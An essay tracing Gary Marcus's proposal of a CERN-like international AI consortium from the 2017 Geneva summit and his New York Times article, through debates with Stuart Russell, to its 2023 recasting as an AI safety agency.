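# Gary Marcus's 2017 proposal for a CERN-like international AI consortium

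## The first statement of the idea: Geneva, June 2017

In June 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a large international research collaboration on artificial intelligence, modelled on CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. He made the proposal at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, hosted by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and repeated it the next month in the New York Times. Marcus thought that AI research had stalled on almost everything beyond recognising patterns, and that a few companies were on course to own whatever came next. People now use "CERN for AI" to describe any plan for a large, publicly funded, multinational AI research body, though the purposes of these plans differ considerably.

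CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states fund it jointly, and physicists from many institutions share accelerators that no single university could pay for. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. The scale of the cooperation attracted Marcus. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), a repost of an ITU news item, describes him as admiring "thousands of researchers from over 20 countries" building things that no individual lab could.

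Marcus was then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. His research combined psychology, linguistics and molecular biology, according to TEDxCERN's speaker biography, *Gary F. Marcus*. He had also co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning start-up that Uber had recently bought. He therefore had experience of both academic and corporate labs, which he was about to criticize.

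He was also a long-standing critic of deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI news of the time. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. To build an image classifier, engineers feed a network labeled pictures, and the training procedure adjusts the connections between its layers whenever the network mislabels one. Over many examples, the early layers come to respond to differences between light and dark, later ones to lines and curves, and the last ones to whole objects or faces.

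By 2017 deep learning worked very well for images and speech, but it did not amount to general intelligence, and Marcus was not alone in thinking so. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), Yoshua Bengio, one of the technique's leading researchers, told the summit that human-level AI was still very far off and that nearly all the field's successes relied on supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples. Marcus went further in *Deep Learning*, a paper he wrote at the end of the year, arguing that reaching artificial general intelligence would require combining deep learning with other techniques.

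### The talk of 7 June

About 500 people attended the three-day summit on how AI might help with the Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen aims that UN member states had set for 2030. Marcus spoke last in an afternoon session on the first day. The live captions in ITU's *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017) garble names and drop words, but the order of his argument is clear enough.

Marcus started from a rule of thumb by Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher: if a person can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it. Marcus called this half correct. A person can tell Tiger Woods from a golf ball in less than a second, and so can a neural network, but the network needs an enormous number of directly relevant labelled examples and will fail with only five or ten. The board game Go suited the technique perfectly because researchers could generate as much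 data as they wanted, whereas he said real-world politics was the opposite sort of problem.

He thought the successes were shallow even in vision. A recognition app he had tried in a Hong Kong hotel room mistook a water bottle for a pen. A captioning program that correctly described a game of Frisbee mislabeled another picture as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. Given a photograph of a dog lifting a barbell, a good system might name the dog and the barbell, but a person would wonder how the dog got so muscular.

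His main conclusion from these cases was that the field had made real progress on perception but not on the other components of intelligence, such as common sense, analogy, language and reasoning. One of his language examples was the question of what transistors cost when Apple released the Mac Plus computer. Wikipedia has the release date, but no search engine in 2017 could combine that date with the price.

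The claim of "progress in perception only" was already a little too strong. According to ITU's account, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out at the summit that Google Translate had become markedly better in November 2016, when Google moved it to a neural network. Translation is a hard language task, though Marcus could reply that a program may translate a sentence without being able to say what follows from it.

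Marcus also said that one could plot exponential progress for narrow problems such as chess, where the rules never change. For "strong AI", his term for general-purpose machine intelligence, he said nobody had any data, and he saw hardly any advance since ELIZA, a conversation program of 1965. But without data, nobody can show that progress has stalled either. His view was an expert's judgement, and other experts at the summit would dispute it.

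Marcus then listed what he thought was holding the field back. One obstacle was engineering. Programmers build ordinary software from modules that they can test and then combine, whereas a machine-learning system may pass its tests and work at first, then fail at Christmas, when the assumptions behind its data no longer hold. Another was that statistics are not knowledge. A robot cutting a branch with a chainsaw has to know which side to sit on, and nobody would want to teach it that with 50,000 labelled examples of robots falling out of trees. He also complained of a bias towards assuming that machines must learn everything from scratch, and wanted researchers to build in more structure from the start. A newborn ibex, he observed, can climb a mountainside almost at once, and it can't learn this by trial and error because one fall would kill it.

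Only then did he come to organisation, with a proposal that rested on three premises.

- **Strong AI needs many disciplines at once.** Marcus wanted psychologists, neural-network researchers, specialists in classical AI (the older tradition of explicit rules and logic) and experts in security and program verification to work together. No one lab could house all of that.
- **AI should be a public good**, by which he meant a technology open to everyone and not the property of "one corporation or eight individuals". The number was apparently an echo of Salil Shetty of Amnesty International, who had told the same session that eight people owned as much as 3.6 billion others. Marcus's evidence was patents. Google was patenting very basic ideas in AI, he said, some of them older than Google, and a start-up could not be sure that the company would never sue.
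- **Neither companies nor universities were set up to do the job.** Corporate labs concentrated on commercialising the latest discoveries. Academic labs were small and worked too independently of each other.

Marcus concluded that AI might need something like the nearby CERN laboratory. He offered this as a "maybe" and gave no budget, site, membership or research programme. He then made a more modest wish for a service that would help AI researchers like him find out which humanitarian problems were worth their time, much as Charity Navigator helps donors choose between charities.

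Marcus's premises support his conclusion unevenly. A funding agency could address the shortage of cooperation between disciplines by paying for joint projects, without founding an institute. Public ownership could come from open publication or patent reform as well as from a laboratory. The complaint about incentives gives the strongest support for a new institution. If companies will not do the work because it does not sell, and professors will not because each needs a niche of their own, then somebody has to employ people on other terms. But Marcus spent most of his time on what was wrong with the techniques and very little on why a large institution would choose better ones.

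### A rehearsal at CERN

Marcus had presented much of this seven months earlier, on 5 November 2016, at TEDxCERN, a day of short talks. According to CERN, the event took place in the laboratory's main auditorium. The programme entry, *Why toddlers are smarter than computers*, contrasts recent AI with the ingenuity of an average three-year-old. The talk included the examples of the dog with the barbell and the refrigerator.

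Marcus drew the CERN analogy near the end of his Geneva talk. He said that most AI work went on in individual companies or in small labs working on small problems, and asked what would happen if machine-learning experts, hardware engineers and researchers on child development worked together in a consortium like CERN. He had a scientific goal in mind, which was to build machines that could reason about diseases too complicated for any human brain to understand fully. To show how far off that was, he cited a multiple-choice test for eighth-graders. On a question about what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the history of the planet, most of the competing programs chose the extinction of the dinosaurs over the movement of the continents, probably because they were matching keywords.

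The 2016 version included the mix of disciplines and the complaint about companies and small labs, but not the argument about who would own the results. That argument was new in June 2017 and soon drew the most agreement.

### The debate of 9 June

Marcus returned to the subject on the last day, on a panel about a "roadmap for collaboration". Paul Bunje of the XPRIZE Foundation, the non-profit that co-organised the summit, told everyone to imagine that it was 2030, the world had met the development goals, and AI had played a large part.

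One panellist, sceptical of roadmaps in general, asked what the incentive was, who was going to pay, and whether a government would have to invest because no smartphone app would take care of the problem. Kenny (2017), in *Panellists At UN*, a news report for Intellectual Property Watch, attributed the question to Robert Opp of the World Food Programme and placed it straight after Marcus's call for a CERN, so that it reads as a reply. The captions in ITU's *Investments, Economic Aspects and Designing the Future* (2017) suggest that the speaker was instead Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University. They give no name, but the speaker mentioned having sat through dozens of roadmap exercises for the Department of Defense and other agencies, and ITU credited the point about government investment to Murphy. Opp seems to have spoken next and ended on a similar question about incentives,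 which may explain the confusion. The panellist's question also came before Marcus restated his proposal that afternoon, and it concerned AI projects in general. It is still a fair question to ask about a CERN for AI, and Marcus did not answer it in Geneva.

Marcus made his case more briefly than he had on the first day. He said that by default a small number of corporations would own most of the intellectual property in AI. Problems like cancer, he argued, needed work that would not happen in companies whose main goal was to sell advertisements, and perhaps could not happen in universities either.

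A group in the audience then suggested decentralised research modelled on blockchain, the reverse of a CERN. A panellist, unnamed in the captions but almost certainly Marcus, doubted that this could ever produce machine reading, meaning software that understands a text well enough to state its claims and combine them with other texts. He said that research in the field was already decentralised and had made no progress on reading or common sense in sixty years. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because scattered labs would also have failed if the problem were simply very hard or computers had been too slow, and in either case a big institute would have failed as well.

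Bunje closed by asking each panellist to look back from 2030 and say what had made the difference. Marcus replied that there had not been much progress in artificial general intelligence until 2020. Then AI had opened up, and people had joined big science projects to build the next generation of AI instead of better advertisements, because the task was too big for any one person. ITU's captions are unreliable here. The exercise also required a happy ending, so his answer was hardly a forecast, but it shows that he thought openness and collaboration would lead to the breakthrough.

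The sharpest exchange came about an hour later, in the closing session, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, doubted that CERN was the right metaphor. According to the captions of ITU's *Closing Session* (2017), he argued that CERN existed because physicists had needed a "$65 billion piece of equipment", which is hard for a university to buy. He argued that AI needed no such equipment, and so no institution built around it. Russell did want an organisation to roll out and maintain useful applications, since many successful ones "evaporate" for lack of follow-up.

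During questions, an audience member, evidently Marcus, objected that the true figure was $7.5 billion and that Russell's number was already spreading on Twitter. The captions identify the speaker only as "audience", but he regretted that Russell had missed "my talk" and went on to summarise it. Neither man gave a source, but the argument holds whichever figure is right, because no university could afford the machine even at the lower price. Marcus's better reply was that the price of equipment was the wrong measure, because the point of a CERN for AI was to collaborate and to give the public a share in a technology that a few corporations would otherwise own. He added that common sense and natural language might be solvable only by a large joint effort.

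Russell did not dispute that major progress in AI should remain in the public domain, but he thought it "remains to be seen" whether a new institution with a very large number of researchers was the way to achieve that. He rejected outright the claim that strong AI had made no progress. He said there would be no single magic bullet, only many conceptual components, some of which were already in place, such as formal logic, which had been available for two and a half thousand years. The moderator then cut him off because people had planes to catch. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, speaking on a poor line from the United States, had thirty seconds. He seems to have recommended groups like the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had founded to share good practice.

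The two men were closer on the state of the technology than this suggests. Earlier in the same session Russell had complained that AI tutors could not converse with pupils and taught physics without understanding it, much as Marcus had been saying. But Russell thought these problems could be solved in the medium term and that things might be starting to change fairly quickly. If Russell was right, ordinary research would solve them and a new institute would mostly add administration, so Marcus's case depended on the field being stuck.

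Marcus and Russell hardly differed on equipment. Kenny reported that Marcus agreed with Russell that a CERN for AI would not need immense spending on it. The captions support this only loosely. Marcus allowed that "maybe" AI did not need a machine costing billions, but he said so to move the discussion on to other grounds. Still, neither of them argued that AI research might come to need enormous and expensive machinery, an omission that later spending on AI computing made conspicuous.

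ITU recorded the idea in the summit's official report. The strategies from the roadmap session include "CERN for AI" in brackets, as an example of institutions for collaboration. Marcus's sentence about AI as a public good opens the chapter on interdisciplinary work. His line that world-changing AI needs massive interdisciplinary collaboration also appears, but without his name, and it introduces a different scheme, the Global Fund for AI for Social Good suggested by Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-analysis initiative. Russell's objection is not in the report. CERN is on the list of participating organisations, but ITU did not mention a CERN for AI in its chapter on next steps.

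## The New York Times article of July 2017 and the project it proposed

On 29 July 2017, seven weeks after the summit, Marcus made his case again in the New York Times. This section's account of the article is second-hand, drawn from commentators who quoted or summarised it and from Marcus's later accounts. In Geneva he had proposed an institution without giving it a research programme, and in the article he proposed that it teach machines to read.

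### Top-down and bottom-up knowledge

The article opened by complaining that people were overselling AI. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) reprinted a passage the same day in which Marcus granted that programs had mastered chess, Go and poker. But robots still fell over while opening doors, he wrote, and no machine could read as reliably as a sixth-grader. In a passage quoted in Memex's *Despite the hype, AI is stuck*, he called the field "exploding with microdiscoveries", but he didn't think the discoveries were adding up to anything like the flexibility of human thought.

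His example of that flexibility was his three-year-old daughter, who had climbed out of a café chair backwards, through the gap between the seat and the back, without ever having seen anyone do it. Marcus presumed that she relied on an implicit theory of how her body moves and how one object passes through another. No robot in 2017 could have done the same. The story is weaker evidence of where the ability came from, since a three-year-old has already spent much of her life climbing on and off things.

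Marcus wanted a new paradigm that put "top down" and "bottom up" knowledge "on equal footing". Bottom-up knowledge is what a system picks up from raw data, such as patterns of pixels or words. Top-down knowledge consists of models of how the world works, which people use to interpret that data. Marcus wrote that deep learning was very good at bottom-up knowledge, such as telling golden retrievers from Labradors, but no use for top-down knowledge. He gave the example of his daughter, who knows that she is not in the bowl of water that shows her reflection. He argued that a deep-learning system cannot tell the reflection from the real thing because it has no theory of the world.

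He explained how the two kinds of knowledge work together in a later interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). The raw image of ripples in a stream might suggest a car, but a person knows that cars don't float and dismisses the resemblance as noise. Statisticians do much the same when they weigh new evidence against how likely something was beforehand. The example shows why a perceiver needs both kinds of knowledge, but it doesn't show that engineers have to build in the top-down kind. A network trained on enough streams and cars might learn for itself that the two seldom go together, so someone could accept Marcus's example and still conclude that the answer was a bigger network.

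By 2021 Marcus had made the formula more specific. He wanted neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules and stored knowledge. These systems would also need a very large store of facts about the world, a way of reasoning over it, and a continually updated model of the situation at hand. To show what existing systems lacked, he used an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of the time. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given it a story about a thirsty person who adds grape juice to some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die, although mixing these two harmless drinks produces another harmless drink.

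### How a machine would read a medical experiment

Marcus told the Carnegie Council that his rallying cry for the institute had been "language understanding for medicine". It is harder to tell how prominent medicine was in the article. In the part that Memex quotes, Marcus mentions it as one of the "grander projects" that better AI would make possible. In October 2023, he recalled that his focus in 2017 had been medicine, not safety.

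Doctors cannot keep up with the medical literature. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis (2019) put the number of medical papers published at seven thousand a day. In the 2021 interview, Marcus guessed at a thousand articles a minute, about two hundred times as many. Marcus wanted a system that could read a report of an experiment, work out whether it had a control group, understand what the researchers had learned, and integrate that with another study.

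In an invented example, a paper reports that 200 patients took a new drug, that 200 others took a sugar pill, and that both groups recovered equally fast. The patients on the sugar pill are the control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug. The paper may never use the word "control", so a keyword search for it would miss this paper but return one that uses the word only to say it had no control group. The reader also has to recognize that the drug made no difference, even though a report of a cure would contain the same words, "drug" and "recovered". If an earlier study without a control group found that most patients on the drug got better, the two results do not conflict, because those patients might have recovered anyway. Neither paper states this conclusion, so the reader has to infer it from both, using some knowledge of how experiments work.

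Marcus accepted keyword search as a way of finding things. He told the Carnegie Council that it was easy to build a system that returned every match for COVID-19 and DNA. In an earlier interview, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, he had said that the right keywords would find any sentence on the web, but that no system could be trusted to summarise an article.

He and Davis tested a more advanced search tool, Google's Talk to Books, which turned the sentences of 100,000 books into lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning and returned the twenty closest to a question. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", only 10 per cent of the answers named him, and when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. The tool also failed to name the oldest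 Supreme Court justice of 1980, apparently because no sentence in the collection stated who it was. A person could work it out from a list of justices in a couple of minutes.

Two critics of the field put these few questions to one product, and the results are better evidence about retrieval in 2018 than about deep learning in general. The chapter also shows the danger of arguing from single failures, because Google Translate stopped making one of the mistakes between the first draft and the edit, although leaving off the full stop brought it back.

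Marcus and Davis's deeper reason for pessimism was that writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. They gave the example of a doctor who asks a patient whether he gets chest pain on exertion. The patient replies that he was cutting the yard last week and felt as if an elephant were sitting on him. He means yes, but to understand that, a reader has to know that yard work is exertion, that elephants are heavy, and that the man is speaking figuratively.

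A system that reads medical literature would therefore need an enormous amount of background knowledge, and Marcus thought that someone would have to assemble it. He told the Carnegie Council that the project required "a large knowledge base that nobody wants to make by themselves". Building one takes many people and many years, with few publications or sales along the way, and the result is of little use until it is large. *Rebooting AI* gives an earlier example of this difficulty. Researchers such as Roger Schank at Yale tried to write down the knowledge that a reader brings to a story, but the field gave up on the problem because collecting so much knowledge was daunting, then moved on to web search and recommendation engines.

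Doug Lenat's Cyc was already a large, long-running attempt to encode common sense in a form that a computer can reason with, and Marcus cited it. He said that Cyc, given a suitable description of *Romeo and Juliet*, could reason about what people might believe once Juliet has drunk the potion that fakes her death. He also admitted that Cyc had not become what Lenat hoped. It may have fallen short because too few people worked on it, in which case a consortium like CERN would help, but it may also be that people cannot write down common sense in this way, however many of them try.

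### From the diagnosis to the institution

The fullest account of the institutional argument is by Hill (2018), in *Why we need a CERN for AI*, an essay for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Together with Marcus's later explanations, it gives an argument of roughly this form:

1. Machine reading is a foundation for any truly intelligent system, and society would gain a great deal from it.
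2. It needs expertise from several subfields and a large shared resource, which is more than an academic lab can manage.
3. Large companies could afford it, but it is not central enough to their business.
4. Therefore a public, international body should take it on and share the results.

Hill quotes Marcus as saying that machine reading "represents a lifetime of work for any single university lab". That is plausible, but university labs routinely divide up problems too big for any one of them by publishing and building on each other's results. Marcus needs evidence that this was not working in AI. Hill supplies some from Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who complained that each group was creating its own methods, infrastructure and datasets, with no common platform. But Slusallek's model for improvement was the Human Genome Project, which coordinated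 existing research centres and had no central laboratory like CERN's.

The premise about companies is weaker. Marcus conceded in 2021 that Google had enough money to do whatever it wanted, so the premise depends on what Google wanted. Yet he and Davis had written in 2019 that the inability to understand ordinary text was "a significant bottleneck in a huge range of potential commercial applications", among them reading contracts and financial reports. A company that removed that bottleneck would make a fortune. Marcus could instead rely on the version of the premise in New Savanna's summary, that industrial labs were too focused on short-term results, but a rich company might accept a longer wait once the reward looked close enough.

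Marcus's Geneva argument about ownership assumes that a company might succeed, which is in tension with the premise that companies will not do the work. He can hold both views as a hedge, since a public body could solve the problem if companies neglect it and stop them from owning the answer if they solve it. An institute working on a neglected problem can take its time, but one that exists to prevent a monopoly has to keep pace with the richest companies in the world.

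The premises also don't require the body to be international, since a single wealthy government could pay for a knowledge base. Hill's reason for involving many countries was that AI research had begun to resemble an arms race, with governments and companies guarding their results.

The claim that deep learning is not enough does not by itself justify a public institution. Marcus later founded another start-up, Robust.AI, and was running it when he argued for adding symbols to neural networks on the Mindscape podcast episode *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he now thinks that the big AI companies have quietly begun to use symbolic methods, such as in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. If he is right, his claim about deep learning was at least partly correct, and private firms acted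 on it without a CERN-like consortium.

People can also support the institution without accepting Marcus's diagnosis. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage outlines a CERN for AI in which countries and companies would build secure data centres together and safely scale AI far beyond human intelligence. Someone who thinks that deep learning needs only more computing power could support that plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also talks about an international equivalent of CERN, as New Savanna (2026) noted, and he runs the kind of corporate lab that Marcus wanted to bypass.

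The knowledge base connects Marcus's two claims. If machines need top-down knowledge, and large teams have to write it down and maintain it, then AI research requires something expensive that nobody will build alone. This would have been a good answer to Stuart Russell's objection in Geneva that AI had no equivalent of CERN's accelerator, but Marcus did not give it there. If machines can instead learn the same knowledge from enough text, only his argument about ownership still supports the consortium.

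### How closely the project resembled CERN

CERN was established by a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, which limits it to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, bars it from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Under the *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, the members' shares of the budget change when another state joins. CERN had 22 member states, according to a presentation it produced about a month after Marcus's article (CERN, 2017).

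| | CERN | Marcus's project, in his later accounts and those of commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Fundamental physics, with no military work | Machine reading, especially of medical research |
| Shared equipment | Accelerators and detectors | A large knowledge base; Hill adds a basic architecture that other labs could plug into |
| Membership | 22 states in 2017 | International, with no countries named |
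| Funding | Contributions from member states | Unspecified |
| Openness | Required by treaty | AI as a public good, with no rules on patents or licences |

The article may have filled the gaps in the right-hand column. On money, New Savanna quotes only Marcus's envy of CERN's "thousands of scientists and billions of dollars of funding". For a sense of scale, Hill compared the European Commission's new €1.5 billion AI initiative with the $15 billion that one Chinese company, Alibaba, was putting into AI and quantum computing.

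Physicists have to share a collider because there is only one and its running time is scarce, but anyone can copy a knowledge base. Once an institute had published its knowledge base, countries that had paid nothing could use it as freely as the members. This is a good reason for public funding, since no private builder could recover the cost, but it also gives each government a reason to let the others pay. Companies could use the knowledge base too, and those with the most computers and engineers would probably gain the most, so openness would have stopped Google from owning the results without making it less dominant.

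Openness would also have been harder to maintain than at CERN. Few people stand to make money from a new particle, but software that understands medical papers could also read contracts or intercepted messages. Members would therefore have had commercial and military reasons to withhold results, and good intentions would not have been enough to prevent this. In 2018 Hill named OpenAI, then with about 50 staff, as one of the few collaborative efforts in the field. Three years later Marcus complained to the Carnegie Council that OpenAI would not give him official access to GPT-3 or let outsiders see its training data.

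Marcus cared most about common purpose. In 2021 he said that others had taken up versions of his idea but had left out the essential part, a shared mission that rallies many people around one problem or a few. He envied CERN for being less driven by ego than most of science. But AI researchers in 2017 lacked the broad agreement on what to build that physicists had at CERN. By Marcus's own account, the influential people in the field wanted machines to learn everything from raw data and had little patience with other ideas. None of the accounts explains who would have chosen the institute's scientific programme. Governments might well have ended up funding more deep learning if they had asked the leading experts of the day.

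## Later restatements: from machine reading to AI safety

Over the next few years Marcus wrote much more about the science of AI than about the consortium. In 2021 he told the Carnegie Council that *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) had identified ten problems with deep learning, including poor generalisation and networks that nobody could interpret. He said the whole point of *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Ernest Davis, was that existing technology was not on course to become trustworthy. In both summaries he repeated his 2017 diagnosis without mentioning the consortium.

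### Robust AI and the four steps

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) turned from diagnosing AI's problems to proposing a remedy. His goal was what he called robust AI, a system that need not be superhuman but that people can rely on to apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems, combine knowledge from different sources, and carry over what it learns in one setting to another, as an ordinary adult does. He considered this more modest than artificial general intelligence, which he had called "strong AI" in his Geneva talk, but necessary if people were to trust AI in homes and hospitals.

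He contrasted it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds on one case and fails on another that looks much the same. He gave GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, a prompt saying that someone had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and had yet to pick them up, then asking where the clothes were. The model's output was "at my mom's house", which is a place, as the question required, but the wrong one.

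A simpler case shows what Marcus thought AI systems were missing. A small neural network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but it turns 0011 into 0010 and 1111 into 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every example it had seen. People who see the same examples copy the odd numbers correctly. The examples also fit the rule "copy three digits and write 0", but people assume that the last digit works like the others. Marcus wanted AI systems to be capable of the same kind of abstraction.

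Marcus's four steps towards robust AI were neurosymbolic systems, a large store of knowledge, reasoning, and an updated model of the situation at hand. He later listed the same four for the Carnegie Council. All are technical, but together they amount to a research programme that a consortium could follow. Marcus made this connection himself in 2021, when he said that an institute for medical reading would have to bring all of this together.

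In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay Marcus quoted, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that over seventy years, general methods that exploit more computing power had beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. If Sutton was right, governments would have done better to buy computers than to pay a consortium to write knowledge down. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended tasks such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended.

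### The missing mission

In 2021 Marcus complained that other versions of his idea lacked a shared mission, which was partly a criticism of scientists. He told the Carnegie Council that people at CERN get their publications but work as parts of a big machine, with "a little bit of me but a lot of us". He did not think the field would get to AI without something similar.

He may have reversed cause and effect. Physicists at CERN have to cooperate because their data come from an accelerator that none of them could run alone. AI researchers who tired of the common goal could leave and do the same work at a company.

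In the same interview, Marcus came close to arguing for safety research. He wanted a program that could take a sentence or an action, together with some knowledge of the world, and judge whether it respected a set of values, starting with not harming people. Anyone can tell that you shouldn't throw a mug out of a third-floor window above a busy pavement, and that throwing an empty styrofoam cup would be less serious. He said nobody knew how to program this, because a machine would first need to represent what a person is and what harm is. On this view, the research that makes AI more capable also makes it safer. But the purpose he proposed for the institute was still medicine. When his interviewer, Anja Kaspersen, suggested that CERN had a kind of built-in ethical oversight because its scientists scrutinise each other's work, he agreed and moved on to ego.

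### The turn to safety in 2023

In April 2023 Marcus proposed a new purpose for the institution, AI safety. Large language models, the deep-learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were by then widely used by the public. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an article for The Economist, Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned of cybercrime, new toxins and a wave of misinformation before the 2024 American election.

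They proposed an International Agency for AI. Marcus quoted their description of it in a blog post from the following weeks, *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, as "global, neutral, non-profit" and tasked with finding "governance and technical solutions" for safe and peaceful AI. The official description of his TED talk that month, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), calls for a global non-profit "to regulate the tech".

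The new proposal was still for an international, non-commercial body, but it left out medicine. In 2017 Marcus had wanted a public rival to the corporate labs, whereas he and Reuel now sought "guidance and buy-in" from large technology companies as well as from governments, universities and non-profits.

In the same post, Marcus claimed Geoffrey Hinton as an ally, although Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disagreed with him about nearly everything technical. Hinton had just left Google and told the New York Times that the best hope was for leading scientists to collaborate on ways of controlling AI. Marcus thought Hinton had arrived at "a very similar place". Their positions were similar on research, but Hinton's remark did not mention an agency with authority over companies.

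Marcus returned to the CERN comparison on 16 May, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he first asked for independent scientists to have access to AI systems before their release, in something like a clinical trial. He then said that the world "may" ultimately need something like CERN, but "focused on AI safety rather than high energy physics". The proposal was as tentative as it had been in Geneva, and he spent one sentence on it.

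Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that the 2017 proposal had met "relatively little response". But this time Altman told him before the hearing that he supported an international agency, and then said so again to the senators.

Marcus returned to the CERN model at greater length that autumn, in a post dated 26 October according to *CERN for AI*, a page from the European AI research network CLAIRE. He wrote that his focus in 2017 had been medicine, but that many of his original arguments about individual labs and profit-driven companies still held for safety. He conceded that every large company was doing some safety work, but said that their combined work had not yielded much. He wrote that nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, resist users who tried to talk it into unethical answers, or foresee the harm its advice might do. He called Anthropic's "Constitutional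 AI", which trains a model on a set of written principles, the best idea available but still inadequate.

The old argument about incentives is stronger for some of these problems than for others. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, so companies have good reason to fix it. They have less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, such as voters who see faked recordings of politicians. Public money is easier to justify for preventing that kind of harm than it was for machine reading, which could have made a company rich.

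Marcus also loosened the condition he had insisted on two years earlier, that a consortium focus on one problem or a small set of them. He now backed a "CERN for AI safety" provided it balanced "the portfolio of risks", from present-day misuse to machines that escape human control. Those problems have little in common, and it is hard to see a single project, comparable to the search for a new particle, that would unite the people working on them.

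### A laboratory and a regulator

The phrase "governance and technical solutions" covers two different jobs. A laboratory needs researchers, computers, many years of funding and the freedom to pursue ideas that may fail. It doesn't need authority over others; CERN, for example, can't stop another laboratory's experiment. A regulator must be able to delay or forbid a release, demand information that a company would rather withhold, and punish companies that disobey. Only governments can grant those powers, so a non-profit can't acquire them just by being neutral, and an international regulator would need many governments to agree to grant them.

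At a Senate hearing in May, a senator asked the witnesses what they would do as king or queen for a day. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* gives Marcus's first two answers as a safety review before widespread deployment, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a "nimble monitoring agency". He added detail in June in his written answers to the committee, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). A company planning a large release would have to present a case that its system was safe, and outside experts could ask for more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. He listed funding for research on AI that could reason about human values separately from a national agency and a global one to coordinate policy.

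There are good reasons to keep research and regulation separate. An institute that built its own AI systems would be a poor judge of them, and companies would suspect it of favouring its own systems over theirs. CERN publishes its results, whereas a regulator has to protect trade secrets. Even a safety laboratory might need to withhold a newly found way of making chatbots misbehave until companies had fixed it.

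The companies' involvement is also much riskier for a regulator than for a laboratory. An agency that depends on them for guidance and buy-in is exposed to regulatory capture, in which the biggest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus was "really, really worried" about this, and he complained that officials were posing with technology executives while scientists were hardly present.

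Critics of the agency also focused on its role as a regulator. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned of an invasive government that could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. Whether or not that fear is justified, it does not apply to a research institute. By combining a research institute with a regulator, Marcus and Reuel exposed the less controversial half of their plan to objections against the regulatory half.

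But the two jobs depend on each other. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, a paper for the legal publication Lawfare, describes a cycle in which research into risks leads to recommendations, and regulation puts them into practice and then funds research into the questions left open. He proposes an international body for the research step and looks to CERN for lessons. A regulator cannot usefully require a guarantee that nobody knows how to give. A safety laboratory has to study the most advanced systems, which belong to companies, and unless it can afford to build its own, it may need a regulator's help to gain access.

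By June 2023 Marcus was naming the two functions separately. He welcomed British prime minister Rishi Sunak's call for both a CERN for AI and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

That summer Marcus instead launched the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, founded with Reuel and the researcher Karen Bakker and backed by the philanthropic Omidyar Network. He announced it in *Jumpstarting AI Governance*, a day after presenting it at the AI for Good summit, where he had first proposed his CERN six years earlier. The center was to offer "governance-in-a-box", a package of tools, training and advice for countries without the expertise to regulate AI themselves. Marcus hoped that philanthropy would be faster than governments and more independent of the industry, and that companies would have to take common procedures seriously if enough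 countries adopted them. The plan left legal authority with each country, so it needed no treaty, and it included no joint research into better AI.

### Back to the public good

His next book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, came out in September 2024. Hendrix (2024) introduced it in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* with Marcus's accusation that AI companies expect the public to bear the costs of misinformation and deepfake crime "without them paying a nickel". Lawmakers and courts are better placed than a laboratory to address that complaint.

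The Geneva Centre for Security Policy listed Marcus as a speaker at a debate on the idea of a CERN for AI and credited him with first suggesting it. The organisers called the idea ambiguous and asked whether such a body should train the most advanced models, build socially useful applications or do fundamental research, including on safety. By then, Marcus had proposed it for medicine and for safety.

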